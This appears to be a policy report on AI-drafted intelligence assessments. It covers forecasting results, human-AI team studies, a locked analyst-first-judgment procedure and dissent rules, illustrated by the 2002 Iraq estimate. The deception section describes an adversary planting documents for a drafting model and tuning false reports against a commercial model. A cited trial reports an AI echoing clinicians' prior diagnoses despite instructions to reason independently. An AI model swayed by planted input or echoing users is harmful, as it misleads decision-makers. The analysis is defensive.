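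ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with "superforecasters" (people with exceptional forecasting records), has produced similar results. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. One of these systems, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions drawn from prediction markets, which often concern novel, one-off events. However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to extrapolate from them to make the comparison.

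In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, disputes the claim that language models have reached parity with human forecasters. It says the models have not equalled its own forecasters in work for clients, though it concedes that the sample is small. It also cites the large lead that Metaculus's professional forecasters had held over bots, but that lead has since almost disappeared.

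An analyst who edits a model's draft is working with the model, so experiments on human-AI teams are also relevant. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes *augmentation*, in which a person does better with AI than without it, from *synergy*, in which the pair does better than either the person or the AI alone. Only augmentation is common. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell 0.35 short of the better of the person or the AI alone. The shortfall comes from only 54 experiments, and shrinks to 0.20 without eight outliers.

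An earlier meta-analysis by the same team, published in 2024 and covering 106 experiments, had found a similar shortfall of 0.23. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the result depended on whether the person or the AI was better alone. The pair beat both by 0.46 when the person was better, but did 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that pairing hurt performance on decisions and improved it on creating content, and that the studies from 2022–23 alone showed no overall effect. An intelligence assessment involves both kinds of work, so an analyst might improve a draft's prose while making its probability estimate less accurate.

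These findings are a good reason not to let an analyst's objection automatically replace the model's judgment, but they do not show that the analyst should stay silent. The experiments score a single final answer, which a person can affect only by changing it. A dissent adds a second view and leaves the main judgment in place, so an office could adopt the model's probability every time and still print the analyst's.

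### Information the model does not have

In Martin's account, policymakers delegate sense-making to an intelligence service. A model that drafts assessments takes over some of that work, but it can use only the information it receives. In the border case, the analyst may have read a report from an agent whose file the drafting system can't access, or may have learned from a colleague that the agent has lied before.

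The model's average accuracy is not a reason to dismiss an objection from an analyst who has read a decisive report that is missing from the model's files. A model that is right 90% of the time overall may do much worse on the few questions where it lacks such a report, and those are the questions on which the analyst will object.

Analysts can also overrate what they know, even in unusual cases, where people might seem to have the advantage. *Confirmation bias* describes a study in which Liu and colleagues (2021) tested human-AI teams on three difficult tasks, using examples unlike those the AI had learned from. The teams still did no better than the AI alone. The fact that a case is unusual is therefore a weak reason for dissent unless the analyst can say what the model has missed.

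The same reasoning suggests how to divide the work. Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI teams did better, relative both to people alone and to the better of the person or the AI alone, when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. The finding is exploratory, because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, language models are especially well suited to looking up large amounts of data and establishing base rates, meaning how often something has happened in similar cases. The border office might therefore ask the model how often mobilisations of this size have led to war, and ask the analyst whether the agent who reported an attack order is telling the truth. If the analyst disagrees with the draft because of a judgment about the agent, the office has particular reason to record the objection,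 because it assigned that judgment to a person.

### Deception and questions about secret intentions

Hardly anyone affected by a question in a forecasting contest tries to mislead the forecasters, but the neighbouring state in the border case may be trying to cause a wrong assessment. If it plans to attack, it wants the assessment to rate an attack as unlikely. It can fill its press with reports of routine exercises, stage a troop withdrawal for satellites to photograph, or plant documents where a model will read them.

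If an office relies on one model, a deceiver has to mislead only that model. If the agency's tool resembles a commercial model, the neighbour could even test its false reports on the commercial one and adjust them until it rates an attack as unlikely. An analyst who relies on different sources, or who has seen this government lie before, might not be fooled in the same way. States have always tried to deceive human analysts too, often successfully, so the possibility of deception does not show that the analyst is right. But evidence that someone may have planted a report is still worth showing readers, even if the analyst cannot prove it.

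Contest questions also differ from many intelligence questions in that organisers must be able to check the answers, and most resolve within months. A typical Metaculus question in spring 2026 asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. On ForecastBench's market questions, systems also see the current market price, which combines many people's judgments and isn't available for classified questions.

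The border question resembles a forecasting contest question, because an attack by one state on another would be a public event and the question has a 60-day deadline. Some of ForecastBench's questions even come from ACLED, a database of armed conflict. A model with a strong forecasting record therefore deserves weight on the headline probability. That record is much weaker evidence of how well the model makes the underlying judgments, such as whether the neighbour's leaders have already decided to attack or are only trying to frighten the other side. Analysts may never learn which is true, and without the answer they can't score the model's judgment.

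Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional forecasting questions, and asks how much worse it does on other kinds. One such kind is the conditional forecast, which predicts what would happen if something else happened first. Policymakers often need these. For example, an official deciding whether to evacuate an embassy may want to know whether evacuating would make an attack more likely. Alexander also notes that the top forecasters are usually specialised systems, with general models about six months behind. An agency should find out which type of system it has bought before citing contest results against an analyst, although a gap that small may soon close.

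### One model behind many analysts

An office usually gains by consulting several people because their mistakes partly cancel out. If they all start from the same draft, they are likely to make the same mistakes. A standard formula shows how much this matters. Suppose *n* analysts are equally accurate, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two analysts' errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. If each analyst's error has variance *σ*², the error of their average has variance *σ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*n*. The average of *m* fully independent analysts would have variance *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent views:

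*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Ten analysts who work mostly from their own reading, with an invented error correlation of 0.1, count as 10/1.9, or about 5.3 independent views. If they all edit the same model's draft and the correlation rises to 0.6, they count as 10/6.4, or about 1.6. Adding more analysts hardly helps, because at that correlation even a thousand would count as fewer than 1.7.

When other analysts share an AI draft, one who works independently is unusually valuable. Nine analysts who share the draft count as about 1.55 independent views, and a tenth who also uses it adds only about 0.01. A tenth who is equally accurate but makes unrelated errors adds one full view, as long as readers see that judgment separately and give it proper weight. Coordination that makes this analyst agree with the other nine removes almost all of that gain.

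The formula measures only independence, so a shared draft may still be worth having if it is accurate enough. In the example, the shared model would have to cut the variance of each analyst's error by about 70% for the group's average to be as accurate as before. A very good model could do that, but ten approvals would still amount to far fewer than ten separate confirmations.

Using models from different companies may lower the correlation between their errors, but probably not to zero. Vaccaro and colleagues used OpenAI's models to find and read papers for their research, and one of Anthropic's to check the work. The checker agreed with 90% of the decisions on which abstracts to keep, but they caution that such agreement does not establish accuracy, because models from different families may make similar errors. Adding models does not guarantee a better answer either. In the Metaculus contest,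 Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points per question behind the professionals, far worse than the ten best bots, presumably in part because many of the others were weak.

### How much an objection tells the reader

An objection can be useful even if it is more likely to be wrong than right. In an invented example, a model makes 1,000 judgments and gets 90% of them right. Analysts object to 40% of its errors and 5% of its correct judgments. They then become more deferential, through automation bias or because objecting has become more trouble, and those rates fall to 20% and 1%.

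| For every 1,000 judgments | Before | After deference grows |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that draw an objection | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Correct judgments that draw an objection | 45 of 900 | 9 of 900 |
| Chance that an objection signals an error | 47% | 69% |
| Chance of error when nobody objects | 6.6% | 8.2% |

Before the change, an objection raises the chance that the judgment is an error from 10% to 47%. An official about to rely on the judgment would surely want to know that, even though slightly more than half of all objections are wrong. After the change, each objection is more reliable, but the office catches half as many errors. A manager who looked only at how often dissenters were right would see an improvement from 47% to 69% and miss the 20 additional errors that nobody questioned. Auditors checking whether dissent survives therefore have to look for missing objections as well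 as wrong ones.

The value of an objection also depends on how the office handles it. If every objection automatically reversed the model's answer on a yes-or-no question, the first group of analysts would lower the number of correct judgments from 900 to 895, and the more deferential group would raise it to 911. If a reviewer instead settled each dispute, and always correctly, the first group would raise the total to 940 and the deferential group only to 920. The two groups do equally well when the reviewer is right about 64% of the time. Objecting freely therefore produces better results than deferring if the office can settle disputes moderately well, and the reviewer can be less accurate if a missed error does more harm than a false alarm.

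Objections stay informative as models improve, although a larger share of them will be wrong. If a model is right 98% of the time and analysts object at the original rates, only 14% of the assessments they object to would be wrong. That is still seven times the model's overall error rate of 2%. Reviewing every objection might not be worthwhile on a minor question, but a one-in-seven chance that an assessment about a war is wrong would justify an hour's work.

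In this example, an "error" means a judgment that a careful review of the available evidence would have changed. Outcomes alone would be a poor guide to which judgments were errors. Jutarnji list's *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), a Croatian translation of an article in The Economist, raises the question of whether some limits on prediction apply to people and AI alike. If they do, some attacks will surprise both the model and its critics, whatever the rule on dissent.

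### A test for recording a difference

ICD 203 sets no threshold for the "significant differences" that customers must hear about. If agencies printed every disagreement, readers would soon ignore them all. The following test is a proposal, and it applies when the analyst's probability falls under a different term from the draft's on ICD 203's seven-level scale. It asks three questions:

1. Are the two judgments at least two terms apart, as "unlikely" and "likely" are?
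2. If the draft is wrong, could a reader who relies on it make a mistake that would be costly or impossible to undo?
3. Can the analyst name evidence or reasoning that the draft leaves out?

If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, the disagreement is substantial and readers should see it. If the answer to only one is yes, the office should keep the disagreement in the file with the draft but does not need to publish it.

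The border case passes easily, because the judgments are two terms apart and an official may leave staff in an embassy because of the draft. It would pass even if the analyst and the model had used exactly the same reports. Suppose instead that the draft gives an attack "almost no chance", at 3%, and the analyst thinks it "very unlikely", at 15%. These terms are adjacent, but the analyst's figure is five times the draft's. If the analyst can also point to an intercept about field hospitals that the draft omits, the answers to the second and third questions are both yes, and readers should see the difference.

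By contrast, an analyst might think a foreign trade minister is "likely" to resign where the draft has "unlikely", but be unable to point to any evidence missing from the draft. If no important decision depends on the answer either, a note in the file is enough, even though the two judgments are as far apart as in the border case.

Two terms is a reasonable threshold because estimates under neighbouring terms can be almost identical. A draft's estimate of 44% and an analyst's estimate of 46% fall under different terms, but estimates two terms apart always differ by at least ten percentage points. A different reading of the same evidence can count under the third question if the analyst can say which report deserves more weight and why. A bad feeling alone would not qualify, although a specialist's unease may be a good reason to look again before publication.

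The test applies whether the analyst rates the threat higher or lower than the model does. If the model says an attack is "likely" and the analyst says "unlikely", a false alarm could also do serious harm, for instance by prompting a mobilisation that frightens the neighbour into attacking. The model's overall accuracy is a good reason to prefer its figure as the main judgment, but it should not be part of the test. If accuracy counted against recording a dissent, analysts would record the fewest objections to the most trusted model, including on the questions where it was wrong.

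The second question is the easiest to manipulate, because a product owner who wants a text without dissent can call almost any consequence minor. The office should base its answer on the decision the customer faces, such as whether to evacuate the embassy, and write it down before anyone debates whether the analyst is right.

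## Recording the analyst's judgment before the model's draft is seen

The test for recording a difference compares the analyst's probability with the draft's, but an analyst who reads the draft first may no longer have a probability of their own. The writers Bhat interviewed did not notice the AI's influence, so asking analysts afterwards what they would have said is a poor substitute for recording their judgment beforehand. Traditionally, according to The Cipher Brief, an analyst's judgment between products "existed only in their head". If a model's draft changes that judgment before the analyst writes it down, no record of the disagreement remains.

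The remedy is an *independent first judgment*, in which the analyst records an answer and a probability before seeing the model's. None of the US directives described so far requires one, so the procedure below is a proposal. It borrows from a protocol for accountants in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (Huang, Xiao and Wang, 2026). Auditors face a similar problem when they must decide whether a company is likely to stay in business after a model has written a fluent memo on the question.

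### The procedure

1. The analyst reads the evidence without opening any assessment a model has written.
2. The analyst enters an answer, a probability, the main reason for it, and what would change it.
3. The system locks the entry and records the time. The analyst can add to it later but cannot alter it.
4. The system shows the model draft.
5. The analyst keeps or changes the answer and says why.

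Recording the analyst's judgment before the draft is seen may not make that judgment independent of the model, because the CIA's planned AI "coworkers" would also sort incoming material. An analyst who reads only the 20 reports that a model ranked highest is relying on its choice of evidence even before seeing its draft. The analyst should run at least one search without the model's ranking and note which reports came only through the model.

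People will most want to skip the "what would change it" field in the second step, but it is worth keeping because it commits the analyst to a standard before they read the draft's argument. If the analyst in the border case wrote that a withdrawal of the field hospitals would lower the estimate, and the draft reports no withdrawal, a fall from 65% to 30% needs another explanation.

The model must not have access to the analyst's entry either. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 clinicians diagnose cases with an AI that answered either before or after them. The AI was instructed to reason independently, but The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports that its output fully overlapped with the clinician's three initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second,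 compared with 3% when it answered first. Those figures come from a sample of 58 cases that the researchers examined after the trial. If an analyst enters "likely" and the drafting tool has access to that entry, the tool may return "likely" too, and the office will mistake the repetition for independent confirmation. The simplest safeguard is to generate and freeze the draft before the analyst makes an entry, then keep it hidden until the analyst has recorded a judgment.

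For the last step, the form should offer at least three reasons for a change: the draft contained evidence the analyst had missed, it made the analyst weigh known evidence differently, or the analyst found no fault in their own reasoning but trusted the model more. The third may be a good reason if the model has a strong record on similar questions. The form should include it because analysts who defer to the model will otherwise invent a more respectable explanation.

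If several analysts work on the question, each should lock an entry before seeing anyone else's. An analyst who then learns that a colleague also started at "likely" has an ally, which the volunteers in Asch's conformity experiments did not.

### Four orders of work

The experiments support different orders of work depending on whether an office wants to reach the right answer or keep a disagreement visible.

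| Order | Accuracy | Time | Effect on disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model first | Slightly better when the model is right, worse when it is wrong | Shortest, or about the same as human first | May disappear before anyone records it |
| Human first | Fewer errors copied from the model, but little overall gain among experts | Longer in some experiments, not in others | Recorded, and people seldom abandon it |
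| Both blind, then compared | Better than giving people the model's advice | A second person has to settle each disagreement | Recorded on both sides |
| Model on request | Better than advice that is always visible, in some experiments | Longer | Recorded only if the analyst writes before asking |

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the first two orders among 19 working veterinary radiologists, who examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers together with the image. The other eight gave provisional answers, then saw the AI's and could revise their own.

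When the AI flagged a finding, the model-first group reported it 71% of the time and the human-first group 65%. On the findings radiologists agree on most easily, the human-first group was right more often than the model-first group when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and less often when the AI was right (94% against 96%). Overall accuracy was 90% for the human-first group and 91% for the model-first group, both below the 94% for the AI alone. Differences this small among 19 people are only suggestive. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so writing answers first did not slow the radiologists down.

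The human-first group revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those on which its members had disagreed with the AI. Most of the disagreements therefore survived, which is a drawback for diagnosis because the AI was usually more accurate than the radiologists. These radiologists also found the AI less useful and were less inclined to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. Huang and colleagues worry that in their own protocol, too, a mistaken first estimate could become an anchor.

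Other results are just as mixed. *Who Goes First?* cites one experiment in which giving a provisional answer first slightly improved accuracy, and another that found no difference between answering before and after seeing the AI's output. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022) cites two in which people who decided first were more accurate than people who immediately saw the AI's recommendation and explanation. *From Tool to Teammate*, an earlier version of the clinician trial's report, reports that clinicians who used the AI first scored 9.9 percentage points higher than those who relied on conventional resources, and those who used it second scored 6.8 points higher. The difference of about three points between the two AI groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.22).

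Order may matter more for a machine's text than for a person's. *First Impressions* (2026) reports an experiment on product ratings in which AI summaries influenced people's ratings more when shown before customers' reviews than after them. The reviews had the same influence in either position. Rating products is very different from assessing intelligence, but the result suggests that reading the evidence first gives some protection against the AI text's influence.

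### Comparing two blind judgments

In a third order, the person and the model answer separately. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a version in which the office accepts the answer if the two agree and otherwise asks a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, to break the tie. The paper simulated this by pairing answers from ten existing datasets and did not test it with real teams. The datasets contained more than 41,000 human decisions on matters such as skin cancer, deepfakes and whether an offender would be rearrested.

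In every dataset, the blind method was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. The gain ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and was about 4.5 points overall. In at least two of the datasets, people had given their own answer before seeing the AI's, so the blind method also did better than some human-first arrangements. But it required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

The gain came from disagreements in which the AI was right. People who saw its advice after disagreeing with it adopted the correct answer only 34% of the time, whereas the tie-breaker independently reached that answer 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, but the tie-breaker supported them only 47% of the time. This method is therefore worse for an analyst who correctly disagrees with the AI.

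Its accuracy also depends on how good the people are. Suppose each person is right with probability *p* on a yes-or-no question, and everyone's errors are independent. Two people who agree can overrule the model, so the method beats the model alone only if

*p*² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²)

is greater than the model's accuracy. People who are right 75% of the time can match a model that is right 90% of the time. Against a model that is right 95% of the time, they would have to be right about 81% of the time. On many questions of the kind that forecasting contests use, analysts may soon fall short of that.

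An intelligence office can adopt the useful half of the method, the blind comparison, without discarding the view that loses the tie-break. A second analyst who has seen neither answer gives a view, and the product owner uses it to choose the main judgment. The losing view can still be published as a dissent. Bringing in a second analyst also helps because people who answer first tend not to seek a second opinion.

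### Cognitive forcing

Making people answer first is one kind of *cognitive forcing*, a design that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think. Doctors and pilots used checklists and the "diagnostic time-out" for this purpose long before AI. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) lists four versions for AI advice: showing it only on request, showing it after a first decision, making people wait 30 seconds for it, and giving the AI's explanation without its recommendation. It also reports that people who see the AI's answer first decide faster and feel more confident, which helps explain why the safer designs are unpopular.

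Cognitive forcing, such as requiring analysts to record a judgment before they see the model's draft, generally works better than explanations. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports from earlier research that forcing reduces automation bias more reliably on one-off decisions, whereas explanations can make people more willing to accept wrong answers. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task unaided. A drafting tool should therefore link each key judgment to the few reports that support it, because checking a list of 200 citations would take longer than writing a new assessment.

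Forcing can also fail completely. *AI Watchdog* cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric judgments about the risk of violence. The failure was greatest among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. This task is among the closest in these experiments to a warning question, since both involve predicting violence from incomplete evidence about someone's intentions.

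*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which making people consider why an AI's suggestion might be wrong significantly reduced overreliance, but people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. An agency should therefore expect complaints about a locked form and should not take them as proof that the form has failed. It also should not promise analysts that the form will improve their assessments. Huang and colleagues have not tested whether making a first estimate improves accountants' judgments, and their planned study could not answer that question because every participant would make one.

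The stronger argument for the procedure is that it produces a record of analysts' initial judgments. Even if it changed none of their final answers, the office would know which analysts had first reached a different answer.

### The full procedure and a light version

The invented office of 1,000 judgments, whose analysts came to question 20 errors instead of 40, gives a rough idea of the time required. Suppose the full procedure takes half an hour per judgment and completely reverses that drop. It would take 500 hours and bring back 56 objections, of which 20 would be sound. If each objection takes an hour to review, the office would need 556 hours to have 20 more errors questioned, or about 28 hours for each.

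Having analysts record their judgment before they see the model's draft is worth the effort when an embassy evacuation depends on the assessment, but it is excessive for a paragraph on a trade minister's travel plans. Offices should use the full procedure for major estimates, for warning questions, and whenever a new judgment would replace the existing analytic line on war, a coup or a large loss of life.

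A light version would be enough for daily products. Before opening the draft, the analyst picks one of ICD 203's seven likelihood terms and types one sentence giving the main reason. The full form appears only if the draft's term is two or more terms away from the analyst's. At two minutes per judgment, the same calculation gives about four and a half hours for each extra error questioned. This assumes that the light version works as well as the full one, which is doubtful.

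*Who Goes First?* gives a reason not to exempt routine work altogether. When the AI flagged a finding that was not critical to the animal's health, the model-first group reported it 76% of the time and the human-first group 65%. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. The radiologists apparently used their own judgment on critical findings and relied more on the AI for the rest. If analysts behave the same way, the draft will influence them most in the daily paragraphs that seem too minor to require a form, and those paragraphs gradually become the analytic line.

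Junior analysts may need to record their judgment in full more often than their work seems to justify. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) followed 20 professionals and found that novices more often copied and pasted the AI's output and reviewed it only superficially, while experts broke tasks down and steered the system. Ways of working that preserved people's understanding tended to leave more of the task unfinished, so a manager who wants both understanding and a finished task should set a longer deadline.

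### What the record should hold

The locked entry covers only the analyst's side. To reconstruct how an assessment came to say "unlikely", a reviewer also needs to know what the model had in front of it and what people did with its text. The file for each assessment should therefore contain:

- the model's name, version and settings, and the date and time of the run
- the full prompt, including any standing instructions that the agency or the supplier wrote
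- the sources the model could search, those it retrieved, and any relevant files it could not open
- the draft exactly as the model produced it
- every other draft that anyone generated on the same question, including those nobody used
- each key judgment that changed between the draft and publication, with the old and new wording, the person who changed it and the reason
- the analysts' locked entries and their later answers

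Discarded drafts matter because a model can give different answers to the same question. A product owner who dislikes "likely" can rerun or reword the prompt until the model returns "unlikely". If the file holds only the last draft, it will look as if the model gave one clear answer.

Huang and colleagues suggest two safeguards that would transfer easily. Their system stores a *hash* of the model's output, a short code that is computed from the text and changes if anyone alters a word. It also keeps a record open until each challenged claim has exactly one outcome: the reviewer addressed it, accepted it with a reason, or withheld the decision. In the border case, the product owner could not close the file while the analyst's point about the field hospitals had no answer. But Huang and colleagues stress that such checks show only that the steps took place in order, and that a complete record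 can still contain a poor judgment.

Most of this record belongs in the file, not in the published assessment. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206) tells analysts to give readers enough sourcing information but avoid exhaustive lists. Readers need to see the dissent and, under ICD 505, a notice of AI's role in producing the text.

### The December 2024 citation standard

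ODNI's December 2024 standard on citing open-source and commercial data, Intelligence Community Standard (ICS) 206-01, already requires part of this record for some material. A trainer interviewed by Federal News Network said the standard applies to all-source analysis as well as open-source reports. It replaced a 2017 version that was not public and, according to Pangea Research, did not mention AI.

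The standard treats an AI tool as a source whose reliability the reader must be able to judge. According to Zubic's *ICS 206–01*, analysts must document the tool's name, measures of its performance, the origin of its training data, and the model's version and relevant settings. Mason, in *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, quotes the standard's example for generative AI, which names a platform and gives the full prompt, a request for a formal report on Beijing with citations from National Geographic. If a source changes rapidly and helped shape a product's conclusions, analysts must keep a record of it for at least a year. Zubic notes that longer periods apply to products such as National Intelligence Estimates.

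These rules would work well if a model summarised the neighbouring state's newspapers for the border assessment. They fit poorly if it read intercepts and agents' reports and wrote the key judgment, because the standard covers public and commercial information. Neither Pangea Research nor Zubic describes a requirement to record what the analyst thought before seeing the model's draft, which of the model's judgments people changed, or how many drafts they threw away.

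An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues for broader standards, built into analysts' tools, that cover the data given to AI, the tracing of prompts and the reasons for choosing a model. It also warns that tradecraft can turn into a "performative, backward-looking bureaucratic exercise". A locked form for recording the analyst's judgment could easily become one.

### How the procedure fails

The most likely failure is that analysts will write token entries. An analyst with four drafts to clear types "roughly even chance", gives "mixed reporting" as the reason, and opens the draft. Signs of this include entries made seconds after the file opens, the same sentence repeated under unrelated questions, and "new information" listed as the only thing that would change the answer. Sending entries back for more detail will mostly produce longer token entries. Requiring fewer entries and allowing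 time for each is better.

A second failure, which is harder to see, is that analysts' "first" judgments may be copies of the model's earlier ones. The border question will probably come up every week, and by the third week everyone in the office will have read two model drafts on it. An analyst might also have put the question to another chatbot the day before. The office should suspect copying if entries repeat phrases from an old draft or cite the same reports in the same order. Analysts should record on the form whether they have already seen a model's answer to the question, and when. On a long-running question, the office could bring in someone from another desk each month who has read the evidence but none of the drafts.

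Locked entries also lose their value if supervisors can read them. Analysts who expect the head of the office to look will enter the office's established view, and the system will then record their caution as independent judgment. A sudden shift in entries towards the established view is one sign of this, and an access log showing that someone opened them before publication is a clearer one. Entries should stay sealed until the analyst has given a final answer, and supervisors should never use them to assess performance.

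The product owner has a legitimate interest in the analysts' initial judgments. If four of five analysts began at "likely" and all five now accept "unlikely", whoever signs the assessment ought to know. The office could release the count without names once everyone has answered. That works in an office of twelve but not in an office of two, where the count can reveal who gave which judgment. A small office would have to pool its entries with another's or let the analysts decide whether to disclose their own.

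It is also a failure if analysts never revise their recorded judgment, even when the draft contains a decisive report they had missed. They may be defending the judgment because it is on file. Managers can reduce this by treating a well-explained change of mind as good work.

### The form for the border case

All the details below are invented. The analyst's probability and confidence have separate fields, in keeping with ICD 203.

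| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Will the neighbouring state attack across the disputed border within 60 days? |
| Earlier model answers seen | None |
| Evidence read | 46 reports, 31 of them found only through the model's ranking |
| First judgment | Likely, 65% |
| Confidence in the basis | Moderate: one good intercept, one agent with a mixed record |
| Main reason | The intercept shows field hospitals moving forward, which earlier exercises did not involve |
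| What would change it | The hospitals withdraw, or earlier exercises turn out to have included them |
| Entry locked | 09:40 |
| Draft opened | 09:41 |
| Model's judgment | Unlikely, 30% |
| Model's main reason | Most mobilisations of this size in the past ended without an attack |
| Evidence missing from the draft | The field hospital intercept, held in a file the model could not open |
| Final judgment | Likely, 60% |
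| Reason for the change | The historical comparison deserves some weight, but it does not account for the hospitals |
| Outcome | Difference remains; sent to the product owner |

The analyst learned something from the model and moved five points, but did not switch. The difference still meets the test for publication on all three questions. The product owner now has to deal with a specific disagreement that began before the draft could influence the analyst and continued after the analyst read it.

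## Writing a dissent rule that covers disagreement with a model

The analyst in the border case has recorded a judgment and read the model's draft, and still disagrees with the draft. The agency's rule on dissent determines whether a policymaker learns of this disagreement. American law already has such a rule, but Congress and ODNI wrote it for disagreements between people.

### The law and the directive

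Section 3024(h)(3) of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* gives the main duty to the Director of National Intelligence, who must ensure that "substantial differences in analytic judgment" receive full consideration, reach policymakers and appear in the products themselves. Congress added the last requirement in December 2022. The earlier wording covered all differences, not just substantial ones, but an agency could comply by mentioning a disagreement in a briefing and leaving it out of the assessment. The current text does not define "substantial", and it gives an individual analyst no right to demand publication.

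ODNI has since amended ICD 203 to conform to the National Security Act, adding annual training for analysts, but the directive's seventh standard still does not require products to document differences. An agency that fully complies with the directive could still fail to meet the statute's requirements.

Neither text covers disagreement with a model. A model is not an element, so disagreement with its draft falls outside the seventh standard's only example, though the words "such as" allow for other cases. ODNI defines a judgment as a conclusion based on intelligence, analysis and assumptions, but doesn't specify who must draw it. The better reading is that the model's "unlikely" becomes the office's judgment once the product owner approves it. On that reading, the analyst disagrees with the office, and the statute applies if the difference is substantial. The product owner could still reply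 that the analyst has only rejected a tool's output, as ICD 505 allows, and that there is no disagreement between analysts.

Custom doesn't help a lone analyst much either. Agencies can record dissent in footnotes to formal estimates because they take part in coordination as agencies, but a specialist who disagrees with their own office has no equivalent.

The burden of explaining a departure from the analytic line is most uneven in daily reports and other recurring products, which must note when a judgment changes but not when it stays the same. If a model's "unlikely" goes into Monday's report, Tuesday's can repeat it without comment. An analyst who wants to write "likely" on Wednesday has to show what new information or reasoning justifies the change, even if no person ever wrote down the reasoning for "unlikely".

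### The State Department's dissent on Iraq

The best-known American dissent shows the uses and limits of a footnote. In September 2002, during the debate over military action against Iraq, members of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on the country's weapons programmes. These estimates are the intelligence community's most formal joint assessments. The agencies had never produced one devoted to the subject, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the committee's later report. They finished this one by 1 October.

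The declassified text, *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), gives the majority view that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) disagreed. It accepted that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to keep and acquire relevant capabilities. But it found the evidence "inadequate" to support the majority's judgment, and declined to predict when Iraq might have a weapon.

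Much of the argument concerned high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. Most agencies thought they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. INR accepted the view of Energy Department experts that the tubes were poorly suited to that use, and thought they were probably for artillery rockets. It pointed to the very large quantities, the way the Iraqis had tested the tubes, and how little they had done to hide the purchases.

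The estimate presented its dissents in different ways. The Energy Department's view of the tubes appears in brackets directly after the majority's, and the Air Force intelligence chief's disagreement about the purpose of Iraq's drones has its own bullet point among the judgments on drones. INR's nuclear dissent is longer and comes at the end of the key judgments. The opening paragraph refers to it without describing INR's view.

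INR's doubts about African uranium were harder to find. Page 24 relays a foreign government's report that Niger planned to send Iraq several tons of uranium. INR called the claims about African uranium "highly dubious" on page 84, at the end of a passage in an annex on the tubes.

Senior officials learned of the disagreement. National Journal (2006) reported that President George W. Bush received a one-page summary in early October 2002 that included the view of INR and the Energy Department that the tubes were for conventional weapons. George Tenet, then director of central intelligence, said the agencies had shared alternative views with the administration, according to *How the White House Embraced Disputed Arms Intelligence* (2004).

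The CIA published a weaker, unclassified version on 4 October. Britain's Iraq Inquiry quotes it, and comparing it with the classified text shows how the wording changed.

| Subject | Classified key judgments | Public version |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons programmes in general | "We judge that Iraq has continued" them | "Iraq has continued" them |
| Rebuilding the nuclear programme | The view of "most agencies", with a reference to INR's dissent | "Most analysts assess" that it is under way |
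| Purpose of the drones | The Air Force intelligence chief disagrees and gives a reason | "Most analysts believe" they are probably for biological weapons |

A reader of these public passages could tell that somebody disagreed, but not who or why. Even the fuller text did not always make this clear. According to a Parliament of Australia appendix that marks what the public version had left out, the White House released excerpts from the classified estimate in July 2003. Representative King (2003) entered them in the Congressional Record and said they stated the agencies' "consensus view" that Iraq was trying to rebuild its nuclear capacity.

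In 2004 the Senate committee agreed with INR that the intelligence had not supported the majority's nuclear judgment. After the invasion, American inspectors found no evidence of a concerted effort to restart the nuclear programme. They also found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, although the key judgments record no dissent from the claim that Iraq had such weapons. A dissent rule can ensure that readers know what the dissenter thinks and that later versions keep the disagreement. It cannot help when nobody disagrees, and it cannot make a government heed a dissent, since the president's summary included INR's dissent.

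### Who may dissent, and about what

A rule could allow only agencies to dissent, as in the Iraq estimate. That puts an institution behind each dissent, and an agency's own review removes weak objections. The Energy Department's tube specialists reached readers because their department took part in the estimate. If they had worked at an agency that took the majority view, their argument might have gone no further than their supervisor. Shared models increase this risk, because several agencies may adopt the same draft and leave only individuals to object.

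The proposed rule lets an individual analyst dissent if they have worked on the question and recorded an independent first judgment. Restricting dissent to teams, or requiring a second signature, would deter eccentric objections, but it would also silence an analyst who is the only one to have read the decisive report. Colleagues who agree can sign the same dissent, and an agency can adopt it as its own.

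A model should not be able to dissent. If the product owner in the border case sides with the analyst and publishes "likely", the model's "unlikely" should go in the file or among the alternatives, unless a person is willing to defend it.

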